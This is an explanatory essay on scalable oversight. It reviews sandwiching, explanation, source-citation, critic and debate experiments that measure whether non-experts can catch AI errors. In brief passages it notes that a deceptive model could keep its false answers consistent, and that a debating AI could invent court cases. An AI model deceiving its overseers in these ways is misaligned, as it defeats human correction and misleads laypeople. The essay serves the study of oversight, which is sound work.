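The power to stop a system can be useful even if the overseer misses most individual errors. Suppose an update makes the fraud detector misread a common type of payslip, and a caseworker has an independent 20% chance of noticing the mistake each time it appears. If it appears in 20 files, the chance of missing it in all of them is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A caseworker who recognises the problem and has the authority to stop the system can then protect later claimants. Repetition does not help if the caseworker cannot see the error. For example, a caseworker who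 cannot tell that the system is matching claimants with other people's tax records could approve a thousand wrong flags without finding a reason to stop it.

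## Whether a layperson can catch errors by questioning the AI

People can ask a chatbot follow-up questions, whereas a caseworker who doubts a fraud flag usually cannot question the system that raised it. A tenant who doubts a chatbot's advice about a lease can ask for the wording of the statute, rephrase the question, or start a new conversation and see whether the answer changes. Lawyers cross-examine witnesses who know more about the events than they do, so a layperson might be able to catch a chatbot's errors in the same way.

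### The sandwiching test

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts work with an AI that knows more than they do, and experts score the results. Until the scoring, the non-experts may not get help from the experts or use anything the experts have written.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) illustrates the idea with medical advice. People with no medical training would try to get a language model to give only appropriate advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. Doctors would then assess the advice, and if it was bad, the researchers would change the method and try again. The researchers hope to find a method reliable enough for non-experts to succeed on the first attempt, without experts to correct them.

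### The first result

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of the test with an early Anthropic chatbot. They replaced the experts with four-option multiple-choice questions that had known answers, and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. Some questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects such as law and sociology. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

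| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who questioned the model beat their own unaided score. They also beat the model's best score by about ten points, so they did better than they would have by deferring to it.

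The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants for each task. Bowman and colleagues started with five per task but dropped one from each group who had scored above 80% without help, since sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if nobody knew the answer. Participants seem to have learned little from this, because their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves.

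On the exam questions, some participants said they asked the model for definitions and single facts before asking for the answer, so that a wrong answer would not bias them. Some put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time. Participants said they learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the story questions, they said they asked for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story for that quotation. This is verification in Fok and Weld's sense, because anyone can see whether a sentence is in the text.

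Participants had no such check on the exam questions, and they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Access to the model raised their average confidence on these questions from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy of 75%. On 84 questions, the participants' combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

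Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and looked for signs that the questioning had worked. On the exam questions, people sent the model more messages when they ended up with a wrong answer (5.6 on average) than when they ended up with the right one (4.5). They did best on questions where they sent no messages. The difference was larger in a second set of data, which Bowman's team had collected with a better model, where the averages were 5.8 for wrong answers and 3.6 for right ones. On the story questions, the number of messages made no difference.

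Recchia and colleagues suggest that people simply answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. With four options, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the others will score about 57%, as participants did alone. Suppose this person stops guessing and takes the model's answer instead, and the model is right on 57% of those questions too. The score rises to

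0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

which is almost exactly what participants achieved with the model's help. The close match is partly luck. The calculation gives about 80% if the model's best score is used, and less if the model struggles with the same questions as people do. But it shows that people could have reached 75% without catching a single error in an answer they did not already know.

This strategy becomes less useful as models improve. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and the model gets a share *m* right, the strategy beats always deferring to the model by *k*(1 − *m*), assuming the model is equally accurate on questions the person can and can't answer. For someone who knows 43% of the answers, the gain is about 18 percentage points when the model is right 57% of the time, but only about two when it is right 95% of the time. There is no gain if the model correctly answers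 every question the person can answer.

People probably asked the AI more about the questions they found hardest, and would have got more of those wrong anyway, so the transcripts do not prove that questioning was useless. To find out whether questioning helps, researchers need to test participants on questions they cannot answer from their own knowledge.

### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

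Recchia and colleagues ran such an experiment with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For the Lojban question, they had to pick the grammatical sentence. They first gave an answer and estimated how likely it was to be right. Then they questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and answered again. They could not look anything up, but their instructions included the methods that Bowman's participants had found useful. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question.

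The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand. They gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's guess, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

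These figures also show roughly how well people told right guesses from wrong ones. Each of the 192 people saw one wrong guess, and 72 of them still reached the right answer, so their false acceptance rate was about 62.5%. They were right 71% of the time overall, so they must have accepted about 82% of the right guesses, which puts their discrimination at about 0.2. They avoided 72 of the model's errors but rejected about 100 of its right answers. By the rule for beating deference, people with this level of discrimination do better than accepting everything only if the AI is right less than about two thirds of the time.

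The conversations gave people some information about which guesses were wrong, but still made them more confident in those guesses. On average, people multiplied the odds they gave the model's guess by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would therefore have ended at about 82% for a right guess and 69% for a wrong one.

### Reading the case for both answers first

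Before questioning the model, half of the participants read two short arguments it had written, one for each answer. This made them more cautious about its guess. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave it by about three, while the other participants multiplied them by about five. Those who read the arguments were also right more often when the guess was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

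Overall, people who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 69% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved from before the conversation to after it. The model was right 75% of the time, and only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than that.

The arguments also worsened people's Brier score, which measures how well their stated probabilities match what turns out to be true. The score for each answer is the squared difference between the stated probability that it is right and the truth, counted as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The average was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. Recchia and colleagues don't specify whether they added up the errors for both options,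 as some versions of the score do, which would double it. The figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing the two groups.

People who had not read the arguments tended to accept the model's guess with more confidence. Because the guess was right three times out of four, that confidence usually improved their Brier score. If the model had been wrong more often, reading the arguments might have improved the score instead.

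### How people escaped a wrong guess

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer despite the model's wrong guess.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The person found contradictions, combined separate pieces of information, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer during the conversation | 20 |
| The person learned nothing useful | 6 |
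| The person seems to have selected the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The person consulted an outside source | 1 |
| The person already knew the answer | 1 |

Skilled questioning therefore accounts for 40 of the 192 wrong guesses, or about one in five. In the 20 conversations where the model supported the right answer, the person only had to believe its reply, which may have changed because of the wording of the question or randomness in the model's output.

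A layperson can notice a contradiction without legal or medical training. A tenant might ask a chatbot in three separate conversations how much notice a landlord must give, and get three different answers. But a model that has learned the wrong notice period would give the same wrong answer each time. Recchia and colleagues warn that a competently deceptive model could also keep its false answers consistent.

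They also tested whether the model could learn from people's questioning. They showed GPT-3.5 one conversation from each participant and told it to imitate that person's approach on 72 new questions, of which it normally got 75% right. Half of the participants knew they would earn £6 if their approach raised this by ten percentage points, but knowing about the bonus did not improve people's own answers. The best approach raised the model's accuracy to 84.9%, just short of the target. It came from someone who had held unusually long conversations, and the researchers think the gain came from giving the model more steps in which to correct itself.

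### When people can look things up

A fair objection to this experiment is that a careful person would check the chatbot's claims elsewhere. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to do so. Each worked through 48 two-option questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using any other AI. This arrangement is called open consultancy, because the AI argues for its own answer instead of one the experimenter assigns. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

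Half of the freelancers also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Those who got suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

Experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it had got wrong were likely to point a non-expert in a helpful direction. People with suggestions moved as far towards GPT-4's answer as the other group when it was wrong, but less far when it was right. The suggestions therefore made people doubt some right answers without helping them reject the wrong ones.

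Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Some participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right.

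Finding nothing is a good reason for confidence only if the search would probably have exposed an error. Suppose a search turns up an apparent contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts 75% confident in an answer should rise to about 80% after finding nothing and fall to 33% after finding a contradiction. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 66%. The freelancers' confidence in wrong answers rose on average, so they either missed contradictions or gave too much weight to finding none.

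Even when the last 39 freelancers could earn $15 for each right answer, doing research still made them more confident in wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, payment and feedback helped people reject many more wrong answers, but most people could check those puzzles with simple arithmetic. Payment could not give the freelancers the legal knowledge they needed to recognise that a rule of evidence has an exception.

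Ten other people answered the questions using only web searches, without seeing an AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Because the group was so small and was recruited separately from the main study, these results can't show that people do better without the AI's answer.

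### Differences between the preprint and the published paper

The 2025 preprint gives the two experiments equal weight. The version published at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, puts the reanalysis of Bowman's data first and shortens the 192-person study, calling it a "preliminary experiment". Recchia and colleagues kept the comparison of 69% and 73% with the model's 75%, but left out the Brier scores, the benefit of reading both arguments when the model was wrong, and the ten people who worked without AI. They added the freelancers' accounts of their reasoning.

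The published paper is also more explicit that its results show little about other methods. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple forms of help, not multi-turn debate, and that confirmation bias may be weaker when judges are experts or the answers are easier to evaluate. But when they wrote, they knew of no experiment in which such a method had helped human judges do better than open consultancy with a leading model.

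### How far the results extend

All the models in these experiments are now old. Newer ones may contradict themselves less often, which would make the most successful form of questioning less useful, but they may also give people better sources to check. In the 192-person study, people could not look anything up. In the freelancers' study, the researchers reworded the law and medical questions so that a search would not return the original question and its answer.

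Rejecting an answer is also more useful than usual when a question has only two options. A participant who saw that answer A was wrong knew that B was right. A tenant who concludes that a chatbot is wrong about a lease still needs the correct advice, and may have only the same chatbot to ask.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a more open-ended task. A model drafts software requirements for a user who cannot fully specify what they want or reliably check the result. The maker of the school-trips app was in a similar position. The aim is a document close to what expert supervision would have produced, and experts who took no part in the drafting evaluate it. This tests whether a non-expert can steer the AI towards what they want, not whether they can catch its mistakes.

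## Whether explanations help people who cannot check the answer

Someone who never questions a chatbot still sees the reasons it gives for its answer. To test whether these reasons help, experimenters show some people an AI's answers alone and others the same answers with explanations, then compare how many right and wrong answers each group accepts.

An early study, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right, according to Palod and colleagues' summary. Later results have been more mixed and seem to depend largely on how far participants could check the answer. The tasks range from mazes, which anyone can solve with enough patience, to university entrance problems that few of the participants could have solved.

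### When checking only takes effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help. According to Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, explanations that made the AI's answer easy to verify reduced overreliance on the AI in the more complex mazes.

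Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to people weighing the effort of engaging with an explanation against the likely benefit. An explanation saves little work in a small maze, which people can solve quickly anyway. Solving a large maze is tedious enough that people are tempted to accept the AI's answer without checking, so an explanation that cuts checking to a few seconds can lead them to check it.

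A simple formula expresses the idea. Let *e* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *s* the chance that studying the explanation exposes an error, and *L* the loss from accepting one. Studying the explanation is worthwhile if its cost in effort is less than

*e* × *s* × *L*.

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and a wrong answer would cost a tenant £500. An explanation that exposes nine in ten errors is worth up to £45 of the tenant's effort. One that exposes only one in 50 is worth up to £1, so it is sensible for the tenant to just skim it.

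A bonus for right answers raises *L* but not *s*, which may be why payment helped Shaw and Nave's participants but not Recchia's freelancers. But this account assumes that people have a fair idea of *s*, and someone convinced by a fluent explanation may think they have checked the answer when they have only read it.

### When several answers look plausible

Zhang and colleagues wanted a task with hard cases that people could not settle by trying harder. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's prediction above the text, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The AI was a simple statistical classifier, not a language model.

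The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. If a share *m* of them chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score was

1 − (*m* − 0.2)/0.8.

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the five answers are equally popular. If 60% of people choose the same profession, it is 0.5. The study used 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong, with scores from 0.1 to 0.66. In a trial run, the most popular answer for each had differed from the AI's, so a participant who agreed with the AI had probably followed it. Each participant saw five of these biographies, mixed with 14 others that the AI had got right.

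Highlights reduced overreliance when the biographies were easy, but the benefit disappeared as the decisions got harder. On the hardest ones, highlights may even have increased overreliance. The researchers had predicted no effect on easy decisions.

This is probably because readers can recognise a bad highlight only if they already have a good idea of the answer. If a biography plainly describes a schoolteacher and the AI has highlighted the word "surgery" in a line about her hobbies, the mistake is obvious. If the person treats patients and also lectures at a university, the highlighted words are real evidence for the AI's choice, but they don't show that another choice fits better. The highlights therefore helped most in cases where people hardly needed the AI. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wang and Yin, which similarly found that explanations improved people's reliance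 on an AI in a task they knew something about, but not in one they knew less about.

Participants also had little reason to try hard, because each right answer earned them one penny. The AI was wrong on five of the 19 biographies, so catching every error would have added only about a quarter of a penny per biography. But the pay was the same for easy and hard biographies, so low pay alone cannot explain why highlights helped only with the easy ones.

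### Checking a claim against documents

People can often use a document to find out whether a factual claim is true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared documents with AI explanations. Each of the 80 participants judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify, and half of the claims were true. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

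One group of 16 people saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages per claim. A third saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had written from the same passages.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

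The first two groups never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so their last two columns show only how hard those claims were. People took about one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half minutes with the passages. But with the explanations they accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts and 87% of the right ones, a discrimination of 0.22. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so they would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict.

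Some participants wrote that quotations from the passages had convinced them, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Another group saw the explanation with the passages, and one more saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. Both followed wrong explanations less often, but neither was more accurate than the group that had only the passages.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants assessed eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. They saw an AI's verdict on each claim, which was right for half of them. All participants could open two documents with a click and had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also read reasons for the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

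| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.37 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.37 |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 0.39 |

The differences in how well the groups judged the verdicts could be due to chance. Among participants who got no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. People seem to have used the explanations to avoid some of the reading, and they were no worse at judging the verdicts.

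These people discriminated better than Si's participants, but the comparison is loose because the claims were different and asking for more research is easier than declaring a claim false. Every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped. Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

Warren and colleagues removed the publishers' names from the documents and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to work out where the evidence came from, and took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. Outside an experiment, unreliable websites can also provide statistics.

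### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. In 11 cases a participant reached the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those the participant had checked a source. One question involved doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant accepted its answer at first but noticed the error after checking sources.

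The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time, though participants did not know this. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
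| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

Some of the figures are negative because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. The useful comparison is between the rows. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without an explanation, sources increased agreement with right answers by about six points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten.

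Most participants never opened a link. When they did, they agreed with about 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a gap of 19 percentage points. When they had links but didn't open them, they agreed with about 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. More careful people may have opened links more often, so the links may not explain all of the difference. The links also led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which users cannot count on in ordinary use.

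Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Anyone can notice this contradiction without knowing geography. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

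In this experiment, only explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so a contradiction was a sure sign of error. Most people who saw one still accepted the answer. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, and there were only three, so something else about those questions may have affected the result.

With an explanation, participants also wanted to ask a follow-up question about fewer of the wrong answers (28%, compared with 65% without an explanation or sources), and they were more confident in their own answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Palod and colleagues, found that people who read a model's default explanations overestimated how accurate it was.

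### Exam problems beyond the reader's level

Participants could have opened a link for half of Theta's answers, whereas Palod and colleagues tested people who had nothing to consult. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the advanced entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. These participants knew enough to follow some of an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. The researchers could not fully rule out that someone solved a problem or used outside help.

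Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest came at random from a larger set. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a $3 fee. There were five groups of 25:

- The first saw only the answer.
- The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, which could run to several pages.
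- The third saw a summary of the trace, written by another model in under 250 words.
- The fourth saw a one-sided explanation. Another model wrote it on instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even if it was wrong.
- The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

The last column of the table applies the rule for beating deference to each kind of help. If the AI is right more often than the figure shown, people with that help would do better to accept every answer.

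| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination | Deference wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 | 62% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 | 59% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 | 65% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 | 62% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with every kind of explanation than with none, and the reasoning trace helped as much as the two-sided explanation. These results don't support their conclusion that only two-sided explanations improved this ability. Both the two-sided group and the group given summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, though Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided group did.

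Their measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, shows a similar pattern. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation.

Traces and two-sided explanations differed mainly in how readily people accepted answers. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with two-sided explanations would reject about seven more of the wrong ones than people with traces, but also about seven more of the right ones. That suits someone for whom accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, however, then out of every 1,000 answers they would reject three or four more wrong ones and about 69 more right ones.

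People who said they could not solve a problem at all are the closest to lay judges. They judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with a two-sided one, 57.0% with a summary and 58.9% with the full trace. The two-sided explanation was again not clearly the best.

### How much of this could be chance

With 25 people in each group, chance could produce differences of this size. Palod and colleagues compared the two-sided group with each of the other four groups on three measures: correct judgments overall, acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong answers. Two of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. People with two-sided explanations judged more answers correctly than people who saw only the answer (*p* = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people with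 one-sided explanations (*p* = 0.017). A strict correction for 12 comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.004, and neither result would meet it.

The first result also depends on using a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between problems. In the raw figures, the two-sided group judged 7.3 percentage points more answers correctly than the answer-only group, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, so the true difference could be zero.

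Palod and colleagues did not statistically compare the traces, the summaries or the one-sided explanations with the answer-only group, so they had no statistical grounds for concluding that two-sided explanations improve discrimination and traces do not. In a rough calculation from their percentages, which treats every judgment as independent, two-sided explanations and traces each raised discrimination by about 0.15 compared with the answer-only group. The 95% interval for each runs from about −0.05 to 0.34, so either might help substantially or not at all.

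The experiment is better evidence about how people feel about explanations, because those differences were larger. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although the model that wrote the explanation had not produced the answer. They said the same of full traces in 56.5% of cases. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67% versus 56%). They rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

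### Whether the reader should overrule the AI

Even if the gains are real, they are too small to justify overruling a good AI. With two-sided explanations, people do better by judging answers themselves than by accepting them all only if the AI is right less than about 62% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time and people judged its answers as they did in the experiment, they would be correct about 67% of the time, 28 percentage points less than if they accepted every answer. With an AI that accurate, their checking would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were more than 11 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

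The limits from the other experiments are not much higher. The limit was about 54% for Kim's participants with sources and no explanation, and about 73% for Si's participants with ChatGPT's explanation. For Warren's participants it was about 71%, counting a request for more research as a rejection. But such a request may take only a few minutes, while publishing a false verdict could be much worse. People with documents might therefore be worth consulting even when the AI is considerably better.

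Palod and colleagues made their AI wrong half the time so that there would be enough errors to study. Their experiment therefore mainly shows whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It gives little evidence about whether people should act on their doubts when the AI is more accurate.

### Features that help

The evidence is strongest for checkable sources. The comparison in Kim's experiment was large and planned in advance, and the effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers. Sources probably work better when they are easy to reach. Kim's participants opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had one, while 64% of Warren's participants opened both documents for every claim. The two experiments also differed in other ways, but putting a relevant passage next to the answer at least saves the reader a search.

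Visible contradictions also helped, but the AI does not always contradict itself, and most people shown a contradiction missed or ignored it. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight inconsistencies. In the Brazil example, it could have shown the two population figures next to the claim about two thirds.

The evidence for giving reasons against an answer is weaker. In both Palod's and Si's experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw both sides than when they saw one-sided explanations. But in Palod's, people who saw both sides were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw a full trace, and in Si's, they were no more accurate than people who had only the Wikipedia passages. The quality of the reasons may matter. In one of Palod's examples, R1 had solved an integral correctly, so the reasons against its answer were a list of mistakes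 that someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule. A reader who cannot do the integral has no way to tell such a list from a real objection.

The most useful reply for the tenant would quote the relevant part of the statute, point out any conflict between the notice periods it mentions, and give the best argument that the clause is enforceable after all. If any of these raised a doubt, the tenant would usually do better to ask a housing adviser than to assume the chatbot was wrong.

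## Whether criticism or opposing arguments from AI help a lay judge

Some of the objections Palod's participants read only listed mistakes that someone might make. An AI trained to find faults might write better objections, and OpenAI has tried training one to help its human evaluators.

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than paid code reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

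These people could check a criticism. Anyone who has the original text can see whether a summary misstates it, and a programmer can open the file and look for the bug. The maker of the school-trips app can't check criticisms of her program. Suppose a critic finds the fault in 80% of faulty programs and invents a believable one in 30% of sound programs. If 95% of programs are sound, then out of 1,000 programs the critic would rightly object to 40 and wrongly to 285. Nearly nine in ten of its objections would be false alarms, and she could not tell which. She could ask the AI to fix everything the critic mentions, but changing code that already works can break it.

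Debate gives the other side a chance to answer the critic, so that she could compare the two.

### Questions about a story the judge cannot read

The early experiments with human judges also used human debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. Short passages that people had picked out of the text did help. A follow-up the same year added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did no better.

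Michael and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one person argued for a single answer that was wrong half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies. The researchers traced 46% of the errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, and 52% of the errors in consultancies to the consultant hiding the relevant evidence.

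Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. The questions were about science-fiction stories and had two possible answers. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit, so debates did not give judges more to read.

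| What people had to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question and the two answers | 60% |
| A consultancy | 78% |
| A debate | 88% |
| The whole story (other people, in earlier research) | 89% |

With debate, people scored almost as well as readers of the story, although Khan and colleagues expect that readers would have scored above 89% on the questions chosen for the study. Their judges were also unusually good, because the team recruited and trained 30 people, then kept the 21 who agreed most with each other and explained their verdicts best.

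It is hard to say why Parrish's judges gained nothing and later judges gained so much. The later debates were longer, the judges had more practice, and Khan's judges knew which quotations were genuine, but no experiment changed these conditions one at a time.

### More persuasive debaters, more persuasive consultants

If debate works as Irving and colleagues hoped, judges should be right more often as debaters become more skilled, because an honest debater has more good arguments available than a lying one. Khan and colleagues tested this by having a model generate up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most persuasive.

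More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Both sides argued better, but the debater with the right answer improved more. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because persuasiveness increased more for consultants with the wrong answer. That may be partly because judges already tended to believe consultants who were right, so there were fewer judges left for them to win over.

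The judges in this part of the study were AI models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. However, Michael and colleagues had found a similar pattern with human judges. Their judges were more accurate in debate, but less accurate in consultancy, when the arguments came from humans rather than from less skilled AI models.

This is the best experimental support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the setting favored the honest side. A liar in these debates could not invent a quotation without the tool exposing it. But an AI arguing about a lease can invent a court case, and the tenant has to find out whether the case exists.

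### Better reasoning or just the missing facts

A hopeful explanation for the results with hidden stories is that the exchange helped judges reason, because each side exposed the weak points in the other's case and judges could see which case held up. A simpler explanation is that judges lacked a few sentences from the story and the honest debater supplied them. If so, a good search tool might have done as well.

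The evidence suggests that judges benefit mainly from seeing the relevant text, rather than from arguments about it. In Parrish's work, passages helped when arguments did not. Judges also did about as well with a debate as they did by reading the story. Anyone who can read English can understand these stories, and a judge who has the right paragraph rarely needs an argument about it.

Debate can still be useful under the plainer reading. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer could also quote the story, but had good reason to leave out the sentence that settled the question, while an opponent in a debate had reason to quote it. Someone without time to read a 300-page case file could benefit a lot from two AI systems that each look for pages that damage the other's case.

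But on the plainer reading, debate would do little for the app's maker, who already has all the code. She needs it to make up for the skill she lacks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that in tests with AI judges, when nothing is hidden from the judge, debate has not consistently worked better than simply asking the judge. The most direct test with people involved non-programmers and code.

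### Non-programmers judging code

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots at New York University with five people who could not program. For each question, they saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function gives. They had all the code and a search engine, so they lacked skill rather than information.

In each pilot, the five people judged ten debates and ten consultancies, all on the same four questions. The first pilot used GPT-4 Turbo and fairly easy functions, and the second used Claude 3 Opus and harder ones.

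| | Right after a debate | Right after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second pilot | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Debate did worse than consultancy, but with 20 verdicts for each method, the difference could easily be due to chance. The verdicts were also not independent, because the same people judged the same few questions.

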